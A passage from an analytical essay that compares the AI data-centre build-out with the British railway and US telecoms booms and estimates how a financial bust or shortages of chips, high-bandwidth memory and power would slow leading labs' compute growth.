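In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) asked Odlyzko and two historians of financial bubbles, William Quinn and John Turner, about the popular view that shareholders lost money but the country got its railways. They were less positive, because the mania produced a large but inefficient network at an inflated cost. This is a strong objection to the idea that bubbles pay for themselves. It matters less for timing, since Britain probably had more railway in 1855 than cautious investors would have built by then.

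### American telecoms after 2000

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the US telecoms boom to 1997 and the start of the bust to 2000. Annual capital spending by telecoms service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. Investment in telecoms and fibre averaged 1.10% of GDP from 1996 to 2003, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). US business spending on communications equipment was roughly a third lower in 2003 than in 2000, according to the national accounts.

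The industry had planned for demand that did not exist. Executives and analysts repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) found that it was doubling about once a year. Meanwhile companies laid fibre, and engineers learned to send many colours of light down each strand. *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko) estimates that from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fibre in the US grew fivefold and the capacity of each fibre grew about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew around 500-fold, while traffic grew about 17-fold.

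Bandwidth prices collapsed. In June 2001 the Deseret News reported that 95% of fibre lay idle and that prices could fall by 60% that year, after a similar fall the year before. Two such falls would leave prices at 16% of their original level. This is close to the drop in one contract the paper described, where the price of ten years' use of a line able to carry nearly 600 conversations fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million in 2001.

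Internet traffic kept growing through the crash. The table uses estimates for the main US internet links from *Internet traffic*, which takes them from Odlyzko's Minnesota Internet Traffic Studies.

| Period | Traffic at end of period (terabytes a month) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 2000–2002 | 80,000–140,000 | 2.0-fold |
| 2002–2006 | 450,000–800,000 | 1.5-fold |
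| 2006–2011 | 3.4–4.1 million | 1.4-fold |

Internet traffic quadrupled in the two years after 2000, while investment was falling. Growth then slowed, and by 2006 traffic was about a year and a half behind where annual doubling would have put it. Fibre was plentiful and cheap, so a capacity shortage cannot explain the slowdown. It probably happened because users were finding new uses for the internet more slowly than before. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* found no crash on the services side, so customers had not deserted the industry.

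### Downturns in chips and in AI itself

Railways and fibre show how a bust affects the use of a technology. The chip industry is a better guide to how it affects invention, because chip makers must keep paying for research to produce each new generation. Worldwide chip sales fell 32% in 2001, from $204 billion to $139 billion, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association, and did not pass their 2000 peak until 2004. Sales in 2000 equalled about 0.6% of world GDP.

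Intel, then the largest chip maker, cut its research and development spending only from $3.9 billion to $3.8 billion in 2001, though its revenue fell by 21%. But it halved its spending on factories and equipment between 2001 and 2003. Its chips kept improving at about the usual pace. Intel moved from 180-nanometre to 130-nanometre circuits in 2001, and to 90-nanometre circuits early in 2004, which let it fit far more transistors on each chip.

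Intel could do this because it was still making a profit. OpenAI and other labs that spend more than they earn would have to persuade investors to pay for research during a bust.

AI research has had its own funding collapses, which researchers call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a report for Britain's Science Research Council, and British funding shrank. The US Defense Department's research agency cut its AI funding in the same decade. In 1987 the market for Lisp machines, computers specialised for AI programs, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. The sums involved were tiny compared with GDP, and nobody knows how much sooner modern AI would have arrived without the cuts.

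Computers kept getting faster and cheaper through both AI winters because offices, banks and households were buying them, so AI researchers benefited from hardware progress that didn't depend on AI spending. AI companies are now among the largest buyers of the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chip makers would have less money to design the next generation, and the hardware available for AI could improve more slowly.

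### How large is the AI build-out?

US spending on data centres and the computers and communications equipment in them is running at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, according to *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026). Some of this would have happened without AI, so the economist Jason Furman also counts only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, much as Epoch AI does, and gets 1.3% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects $10.3 trillion of investment from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year.

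| Boom | Share of GDP | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844–1853 | 3–4% | Average year; the peak was 7% |
| US railroads, 1870–1890 | 2.24% | Average year |
| US telecoms and fibre, 1996–2003 | 1.10% | Average year |
| US AI build-out, 2026 | 2.5% | Current rate; 1.3% above trend |
| US AI build-out, 2025–2032 | 3.63% | Projected average year |

The table is only a rough guide. Van Nieuwerburgh says he assembled the historical figures on different bases, and that the railroad share may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. His earlier draft, from March 2026, gave telecoms 0.8% instead of 1.10% and the AI build-out 2.8% instead of 3.63%. But on any of these measures, the AI build-out is larger than the telecoms boom and could overtake the American railroads.

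The projection already assumes that developers will abandon many of their plans, so cancelled data centres will be poor evidence that the boom has ended. In Van Nieuwerburgh's model, 183 gigawatts of new capacity open by 2032, another 117 gigawatts open later, and 227 gigawatts, or 43% of the total, are never completed. That share is close to the half of approved British railway mileage that companies had failed to build by the early 1850s.

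Some historians worry about the size of the build-out. Ahamed (2026), whose latest book is about the American railroad boom of the 1870s, compares the two booms and says he is "genuinely frightened". If a bust caused a deep recession, customers would also have less to spend on AI. Furman's estimates make a deep recession look less likely. About three quarters of the above-trend spending goes on imports, so the build-out has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market gains. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI investment added much less to GDP growth than to total demand. In the Federal Reserve model that Furman uses, losing both the boom and the stock gains would reduce growth by about half a percentage point in the next year and a quarter point in the year after. Furman warns that this is one model, and it is probably least reliable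 for the kind of financial panic that Ahamed has in mind.

AI also has more paying customers than the railways or fibre networks had at the same stage. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. That revenue must grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total, to cover the data centres that companies have committed to over the next two years. The revenue probably includes rent from AI labs, which pay part of it with investors' money. If so, this evidence is weaker, because some of that demand would vanish along with the funding in a bust.

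### What survives a crash

Railway track and buried fibre last for decades, so a country that stops building keeps nearly everything it has. Chips are used in frontier training for only about four years. If they lasted exactly four years, and purchases had been growing 2.5-fold a year before stopping completely, 96% of the computing power would remain after one year, 86% after two, 62% after three and none after four. British railway shares took about four years to reach their lowest point, and a halt in chip purchases of that length would leave labs with almost nothing to train on. This case is extreme, because even British railway investment never fell to zero, and old chips can still run experiments or serve customers after labs stop using them for their largest models. Still, a long bust would do much more harm to AI than it did to the railways, while a bust of a year or so would remove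 very little capacity.

The same short life would help the industry recover. By the end of 2001, US fibre capacity had outgrown traffic by a factor of about 30 in four years. Traffic growing 1.5-fold a year needs roughly eight years to catch up, and until then nobody has much reason to lay more fibre. Odlyzko noted that the excess of optical and routing equipment attached to the fibre was smaller, and that obsolescence made it less severe. Chips resemble this equipment, because a surplus of them would wear out or become obsolete within a few years and buyers would have to start ordering again.

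Replacement chips could go into buildings that already have a grid connection. Buildings and power make up about a third of the cost of an AI campus, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and they last far longer than the chips. The buildings may still need expensive alterations, because each generation of chips has used more power and produced more heat in the same space.

When a company goes bankrupt, another company usually keeps its equipment running. The telecoms company 360networks spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable that later sold for $18 million, according to Odlyzko. The cable cost about $10 million a year to run, so the buyer could make money at prices that would have ruined the original owner. The same should hold for chips. A one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion to build, and running it at full power for a year takes 8.8 million megawatt-hours of electricity. At an illustrative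 $80 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $700 million, less than 2% of the construction cost. Even after paying for staff and repairs, a new owner would almost certainly keep the chips switched on. Bankruptcies would therefore reduce the supply of compute much less than a halt in new orders would.

Compute could even become cheaper after a bust, as bandwidth did after the telecoms crash. A lab with cash and few commitments would gain most. Anthropic would gain less, because much of its capacity is under long contracts at prices it agreed to during the boom.

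The most important difference for capability timelines is that the AI build-out also pays for inventing the technology. Victorian investors paid mainly for track, and the locomotive already existed. Telecoms companies bought capacity to carry traffic. AI labs use much of their compute to develop better models. Railways and fibre are therefore good evidence that people would keep finding uses for today's models after a crash, since a finished model costs little to keep and would be cheaper to run. They are much weaker evidence that better models would keep arriving on schedule, because a halt in railway building did not make the next locomotive harder to design, while a lab that loses chips can run fewer of the experiments that teach it how to build its next model.

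## How would a shortage of chips, memory or power slow the build-out?

More money speeds the build-out only if suppliers can make the equipment and operators can power it. An AI cluster needs logic chips, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the logic chips busy. A factory step called advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. The finished units then need a data centre, electricity and usually a grid connection.

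Extra buildings can't make up for missing memory, so the scarcest input limits how fast compute can grow. If a year's logic chips are enough for 150 units of compute, the memory for 120 and the electricity for 100, the industry can add only 100 units, and any more chips would sit unused. A teaching calculator from Stanford applies this rule to growth rates. Its default settings have chip production growing 45% a year, memory bandwidth 28% and energy capacity 15%, which makes energy the limit. Its creators call it a toy, and its main flaw is that the rule applies to amounts, not growth rates. A slow-growing input doesn't limit the build-out while there is still plenty of it.

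### Logic chips and packaging

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that the gap between supply and demand was still large. He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC expects to double its output of 2-nanometre chips, its newest type, in 2027.

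TSMC is spending a record $60–64 billion on new capacity this year. On the same results call, it said it plans 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Its second Arizona plant should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3-nanometre plant in the Taiwanese city of Tainan should do so in the first half of 2028.

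TSMC has good reason not to build factories far ahead of its orders. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, a compute researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, explained that a chip factory could ruin its owner if customers don't keep it about 80% busy. He said this makes TSMC wary when a lab asks for 100 times more chips.

Packaging capacity has also lagged behind AI demand, and Newswav's *AI boom is reshaping the global memory industry* calls it as critical a constraint as chip-making. Packaging, like chip-making, depends heavily on TSMC. Wei said he believed that no other company was mass-producing packages five times the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once.

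### Memory

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. All three favour it over ordinary memory (CSIS, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*) but still cannot make enough. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, told investors in October that customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could ship. Its contracts with 14 customers cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. Counting deals still under negotiation, its output is effectively sold out through 2029 (Nexithon Technologies, *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029*, 2026). The company thinks the shortage could last through 2030.

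A new memory plant takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, and CSIS expects no relief from SK Hynix's new plants before late 2027. More money would probably not speed this up much. SK Hynix will spend at least 40 trillion won ($30 billion) on capacity this year, a third more than in 2025, and still plans to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, according to Ganglani (2026), in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. Much of that cash comes from a one-off investment gain, but the company is not short of funds. Heim says that memory makers lack clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and that the few firms able to build them have no free capacity. Manufacturing has also become more complex, which delays new output further, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch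 could drag on for years*.

Memory makers profit from scarcity, so their forecasts deserve some suspicion. Their industry has a long history of gluts, and Wang (2026), in *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*, reports that by July investors were asking whether record spending on AI data centres could bring another. SK Hynix's shares lost about half their value between their mid-year peak and late October. The forecasts of continued shortage and of a glut differ mostly over AI spending. If it keeps growing, new plants will struggle to meet demand, but if it falls, they will produce a glut and memory will no longer be what holds compute back.

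Chip designers can also ease a memory shortage by accepting slower memory. Nexithon Technologies reports that Nvidia lowered the memory speed of its upcoming Vera Rubin chips by 13% so that more of the memory makers' output would qualify.

### Electricity, buildings and neighbours

Developers who cannot get enough power from the grid often plan to burn gas on site, which requires turbines. Three companies dominate the market. In mid-2026, GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of turbines under contract, Siemens Energy 69 and Mitsubishi 35, according to Jaffe (2026). GE Vernova signed contracts for 20 gigawatts in one quarter and shipped 3. According to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026), it is raising its yearly output to 20 gigawatts in 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030. At that pace, it would take until about the end of 2030 to deliver the turbines already under contract, which is consistent with the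 2031 delivery dates it was offering new customers (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*).

Siemens Energy's customers wait three years or more for gas turbines (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*). The company plans to make 50% more transformers, which grid connections need, but only by 2030. It told analysts in November that high demand for turbines could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The Italian manufacturer Ansaldo is returning to the US market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*), so the long waits are attracting new supply.

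These order books overstate how much power AI companies have secured. Utilities and factories in many countries are buying turbines too, and 63 of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts were production slots that buyers had reserved but not yet turned into firm orders.

Morgan Stanley analysts expect US developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than they would need to run the chips on sale in that period. They wrote that chip makers were building more chips than there were places to put them. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) cites this forecast along with two signs of trouble. Developers had not yet broken ground on half of the large projects announced for 2026, and first-time builders account for almost half of the US pipeline by capacity.

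Local opposition adds to the delays. In New Mexico, state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to supply Project Jupiter, a data centre that Oracle plans to use. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events beyond its control prevent it from meeting a contract. Google halted work on two data centres in Finland after a public outcry led to an environmental review. The Week's *Data centers* (2026) collects these cases and cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that developers may complete only half of planned capacity in the near term. That is close to Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that developers will never finish 43% of planned capacity, so a forecast that already assumes many failures needs no further cut for these cases.

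An owner short of power can replace old chips in a working data centre with newer ones, which do far more computing with the same electricity. This takes no new grid connection, but it costs more and retires usable chips. Companies can also limit how many chips sit idle by ordering late. Amazon typically buys servers only a few months before a data centre opens, so it would postpone its orders if the building were late.

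### Longer waits at larger scale

In 2025 Edelman and Ho, writing for Epoch AI, argued that growth in labs' compute would soon slow because larger expansions take longer to deliver. They estimated the lead time at each scale of investment.

| What the lab must do | Investment | Lead time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
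| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrade a chip plant substantially | $30 billion | 2 |
| Build a new leading-edge chip plant | $300 billion | 4–5 |

Investment rises ten-thousandfold from the first row to the last, or four tenfold steps, while the lead time rises from almost nothing to between four and five years. This is the basis for their rule that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time.

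Long lead times need not slow growth by themselves. A company that orders a bigger cluster every year, without waiting for the last one to arrive, will still receive one every year. But Edelman and Ho argue that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once because the returns are too uncertain. xAI's second Colossus expansion needed nearly $10 billion of hardware, and a thousand times that would be nearly $10 trillion. They expect investors to pay for one expansion at a time and wait for revenue from the new models before deciding on the next, so the delays add up.

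They put OpenAI's compute in 2025 at a little over $15 billion, growing 2.2-fold a year. That trend would reach a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, and longer lead times would move the date to around 2035. Lead times grow by only one year for each tenfold increase in the stock, and going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two such increases, but the delay reaches five years because it accumulates over successive rounds of investment. Suppose each round multiplies the stock by 2.2 and takes a year at the 2025 scale, plus another year for every tenfold growth in the stock. Each round then takes longer than the one before.

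| Value of the lab's compute | Years from 2025 on the old trend | Years from 2025 with longer lead times |
|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| $73 billion | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| $160 billion | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| $351 billion | 4.0 | 6.7 |
| $773 billion | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| $1 trillion | 5.3 | 10.2 |

By the fifth round, annual growth has fallen from 2.2-fold to less than 1.4-fold. This slowdown delays the timeline by an amount that depends heavily on the rule. Edelman and Ho also mention increases of eight and four months per tenfold, for which the same arithmetic gives about 2034 and 2032.

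### What has happened since

OpenAI's spending did not slow in the year after the essay. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The first row of the arithmetic above implies only about twofold growth.

Investors did not need to wait long between funding rounds, because evidence of demand arrived long before the next data centres. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 on capacity that was largely in place. Labs also got compute quickly by renting existing clusters, which the lead-time table had listed as an option only for small sums. Anthropic rented the Colossus clusters for more than $1 billion a month, including about 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1 alone. Such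 rentals help the lab that gets the chips but do not increase the industry's total supply.

Growth in the next few years looks more like the slowdown Edelman and Ho expected. The electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Outside forecasters expect 5–6 gigawatts at the end of 2026, and OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" range. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity will a little more than double in 2027, after tripling in 2025 and growing almost as fast in 2026. This slowdown is a forecast, and growth would still be very fast. Turbine and memory suppliers' order books also suggest slower growth in the years after that.

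Edelman and Ho gave several reasons to doubt their own conclusion, and events have strengthened two of them. Investors might learn to judge future returns before each new system goes on sale, and builders can shorten lead times. xAI finished the first Colossus in 122 days, when such a project typically took one to two years, and companies can apply for permits before they have funding. TSMC plans to start its additional plant in Tainan less than two years after announcing it, compared with the four to five years in the table, though it had probably begun preparing earlier. Edelman and Ho also thought that a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or robots on building sites, might speed up the build-out further. But they warned that they might have missed bottlenecks, such as a shortage of trained workers. They still expected a slowdown, but were less sure of its size.

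The essay was probably wrong about how soon the slowdown would start, and investors' caution, which it gave as the cause, has mattered less than predicted. Physical lead times remain, and a company that is sure of its customers still has to wait just as long for a turbine.

### Depth and duration

A late grid connection and a destroyed chip factory could keep the same number of chips out of use in the first year but have very different effects later. The table shows how many months effective compute falls behind trend under four illustrative shocks. It uses the same example industry as before, which starts a year with 100 units of chips and buys 150 more, with purchases growing 2.5-fold a year and methods improving threefold.

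| What happens | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third of each year's new chips wait a year for power | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| A third of each year's new chips never get power | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Chip supply grows 1.5-fold a year, for example for lack of memory | 1.6 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 90% of chip output stops | 5.1 | 10.2 | 15.4 |

A power delay holds back chips that companies have already ordered. The resulting lag stays constant until the power arrives, then disappears. Even permanently losing a third of all new chips delays the build-out by little more than two months, provided that purchases otherwise keep growing as before. A memory shortage sets the build-out back further because it lowers the growth rate, so the lag widens every year.

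The last row approximates the loss of Taiwan's factories in a war or blockade. Some output would survive in Arizona and at rivals such as Samsung and Intel, but the 10% figure is an assumption. If a replacement plant takes four to five years, as Edelman and Ho estimate, the industry would be more than 20 months behind trend after the fourth year, assuming owners keep every chip running. If they retired chips after four years, the lag would reach about two and a half years.

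Recovery could take longer than building a single plant. Every company trying to replace Taiwan's capacity would order the same machines at once, and the main supplier, ASML, already takes 12–18 months to deliver them. Much of the packaging capacity would be lost too, so chips made elsewhere might have nowhere to be packaged. TSMC's expansion will reduce this risk only slowly, because about 70% of its planned plants are in Taiwan. An earthquake that stopped production for a month would be far less serious. By the same calculation, it would leave the industry about nine days behind at the end of that year.

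All these figures hold software progress constant, so they understate the harm from deep shocks.

Export controls can create a shortage faster than any of these events. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China since October 2022. A ban on chips affects the barred country immediately, but other countries may receive more because the factories keep running. A ban on machines takes longer to have an effect because existing plants continue to operate, but it can limit a country's output for many years. CIGI argues that tariffs and export controls also raise costs and delay deliveries for everyone else. Governments can lift a ban as quickly as they imposed it, so how long the shock lasts depends on politics rather than construction times.

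### How prices ration a shortage

Until new capacity arrives, some buyers have to go without, and prices largely decide which ones. Hourly rents for AI chips rose by roughly 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. By early September, the four-year-old H100 rented for $3.28 an hour, 22% more than a month before, because firms that couldn't get newer chips turned to it, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The price had swung between about $2.50 and more than $3 during that month, so the rise is weak evidence of a lasting trend. It does suggest that owners would keep old chips in service during a long shortage, which would soften the loss of Taiwan's chip supply.

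If a lab with a fixed budget paid 30% more for every chip-hour, it could buy only 77% as much compute (1 / 1.3), which would put it about a month and a half behind at the growth rates used above. Most labs would lose less, because long contracts fix the price of much of their compute. They would pay the higher price mainly on new and short-term purchases, like the $5 billion of compute that pushed Anthropic into a loss in the third quarter.

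Higher prices also encourage suppliers to expand. Gas turbine prices have risen by 50%, and buyers are reserving factory slots years ahead (Ehsan, 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). But expanding takes years, so for now the existing supply mostly goes to the buyers who pay the most.

When computing power is short, AI companies often limit usage instead of raising prices. In late March 2026, some of Anthropic's heaviest users exhausted a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes after the company made sessions at busy times count for more. Heim thinks AI companies prefer such limits because they let everyone keep some access. Chip rental prices therefore understate the effect of a shortage, because part of that effect is worse service.

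Rising compute rents, like a credit squeeze, hurt research most. At Anthropic's margins, serving customers would still be profitable after a 30% rent increase, but every experiment would cost more without immediately bringing in extra revenue.

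## How much of a market-wide slowdown would reach the leading labs?

When the world's chip supply grows more slowly, a leading lab's research need not slow by the same amount. The lab can rent a larger share of the world's chips, and it can use a larger share of the chips it has for research instead of serving customers. Neither share can exceed 100%, so these measures can't offset a slowdown indefinitely.

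### How much room the leaders have

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025. Their share depends on how quickly chips are installed after they are sold. Suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Epoch AI later put OpenAI at 1.74 million and Anthropic at 1.19 million, which together are 18% of 16 million or 24% of 12 million.

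The five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Some of the rest went to smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and adverts.

The leading labs' share of the world's compute has been rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. Anthropic's probably grew faster than either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's compute at the end of 2024 at 209,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 145,000 to 298,000, so it grew at least fourfold in 2025 if the median estimate for the end of 2025 is right.

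Suppose a shock slows growth in the world's compute to a doubling each year, while the two labs start with 20% of the total and keep quadrupling their own compute each year.

| | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| World's compute | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| The two labs | 20 | 80 | 320 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 120 | 80 |
| The labs' share | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Part of the year's new chips the labs need | – | 60% | 120% |

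The labs could not quadruple their compute again, because that would take 1,280 units and the world has only 800. From then on, their compute can grow little faster than the world's total.

In the first section's example, where one milestone is three years away and another six, protecting the leading labs from the slowdown for two years would bring both milestones about nine months sooner than if it hit them immediately. If the labs' compute only doubles each year from the start, the milestones arrive after 4.2 and 8.3 years. If it keeps quadrupling each year for two years before slowing to a doubling, the milestones arrive after 3.4 and 7.5 years.

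The table's last row suggests that the real protection is weaker. To quadruple their compute in the second year, the labs need every new chip and another 40 units that other customers are already using. Those customers hold much of that capacity under long-term contracts, and some earn a lot from it. Meta, for instance, credits AI recommendations with much of a 30% yearly rise in time spent on Instagram videos. If the labs won only 60% of the new chips in the second year, as in the first, their compute would grow 2.5-fold instead of fourfold.

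The two labs also start from a larger share of the world's compute now. Forecasts available in May implied that both would quadruple their compute again in 2026. If they did, and the world's compute grew 2.6-fold to threefold, their share has reached between 20% and 31%. Starting from 30%, they would need 90% of the first year's new chips to quadruple their compute again.

Even without a shock, the leading labs could not keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total indefinitely. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the labs' compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, which raises their share from 20% to about 80% within five years. If the world's compute only doubles each year, they reach that share in two years. Growth in new supply has already slowed. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing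 power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI.

### How Anthropic bought its way out of a shortage

A lab can raise its share of compute only if it can outbid other users. In a shortage of chips or memory, the leading labs are well placed to do so. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. A financing shock is more dangerous, because a lab may lose its investors just when it needs their money to bid for compute.

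Anthropic ran short of compute in the spring of 2026, when demand for its coding agents grew faster than its capacity. Besides the tighter usage limits at busy times, customers faced frequent outages, and some businesses left for competitors, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. OpenAI took the opportunity to announce that it would double its own limits, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*.

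Within about two months, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The yearly rent was more than twice Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and Epoch AI thinks it may include a large premium. Colossus 1 alone equalled about a quarter of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 and about half of xAI's. By October, further deals gave Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of SpaceX's compute through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

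The rental moved chips from xAI to a lab with a faster-growing business and about twice as much compute. xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to make up for the loss. In a general slowdown, fewer owners would have chips to spare, and several labs would be bidding for them.

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58% of its revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). About half of the $9.9 billion was for expensive short-term capacity. A lab can pay such prices for a few quarters if its revenue is growing quickly, but this would be much harder to sustain in a downturn that also reduced its sales.

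### Moving compute from customers to research

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on serving customers, according to Epoch AI. These figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors that September, so they include a forecast for the final quarter. By 2025 the split was roughly even. OpenAI's total spending on cloud compute grew 2.4-fold from 2024 to 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, but its research compute spending was on course to grow only 1.8-fold, to about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI. Serving more customers had taken up part of the increase, and a lab could shift that compute back to research in a shortage.

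Moving compute from customers to research would give a lab only a one-time gain. A lab that puts half its compute into research can at most double its research compute, and only by serving no customers. That would make up for one year in which its total compute doubled instead of quadrupling. Raising research's share from 50% to 70% would make up for about half a year of the same slowdown. Anthropic has less room because research already took about 60% of its compute spending in 2025 and 80% in the first half of 2026. At 80%, dropping all its customers would increase research compute by only a quarter.

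The size of Anthropic's reserve is uncertain, though. The AI Corner quotes Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, as referring to a 40% allocation to inference, twice the share estimated from the spending figures. The two shares may measure different things, since cheap and expensive chips can do different jobs.

A lab may also be unable to move some of its serving compute to research, even though it pays for the chips. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, for example, sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds, and this accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

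The invented lab from the first section used 50 of its 100 units to serve customers, 43 for experiments and research agents, and 7 for final training runs. A shock leaves it with 80 units.

| What the lab protects | Customers | Experiments and agents | Final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 40 | 34.4 | 5.6 |
| Customers and final runs | 50 | 23 | 7 |
| All research | 30 | 43 | 7 |

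Protecting all research would mean cutting service to customers by 40%. Patel puts Anthropic's annual revenue at about $50 million per megawatt, so moving 100 megawatts from customers to research could cost $5 billion a year. The first cuts would cost less, because a lab would start with its least profitable uses. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free compute, and Google limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand. After that, further cuts would fall on customers who pay well, and the lab would lose money it could have used to rent more chips.

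If a lab protects compute for customers and final training runs, its revenue keeps coming in and its next model stays on schedule, but its experiments and agents lose 47% of their compute. The lab then has fewer tested ideas for the model after that.

Final training runs are too small to absorb much of a shortage, since cancelling them all would free only 7 units. Their small size also makes them easy to protect. If final runs take 10% of a lab's research compute and the lab loses half of its research compute, it can still run them at the planned size by cutting compute for other research by 56%. A lab's largest training run could therefore stay on trend for a while after its research had begun to suffer, so the size of new models is a poor early warning of a shortage.

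Labs sometimes choose to shrink the final training run, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did this because scaling up its newer training methods would have taken time and it was under pressure from competitors. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

Better hardware can also free chips from serving customers. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their computing power grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, serving an unchanged number of agents would take about 57% of the computing power it took a year earlier. But customers' use has been growing too fast for labs to move the freed chips to other work. This gain also comes from new chips, so a slowdown in chip purchases would reduce it.

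### Which labs would be hit first?

Labs differ in who pays for their chips. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates, with the range in which it is 90% confident.

| Lab | Compute at end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rents, then mainly from Amazon and Google |
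| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Parent company and some rentals |
| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own data centres |

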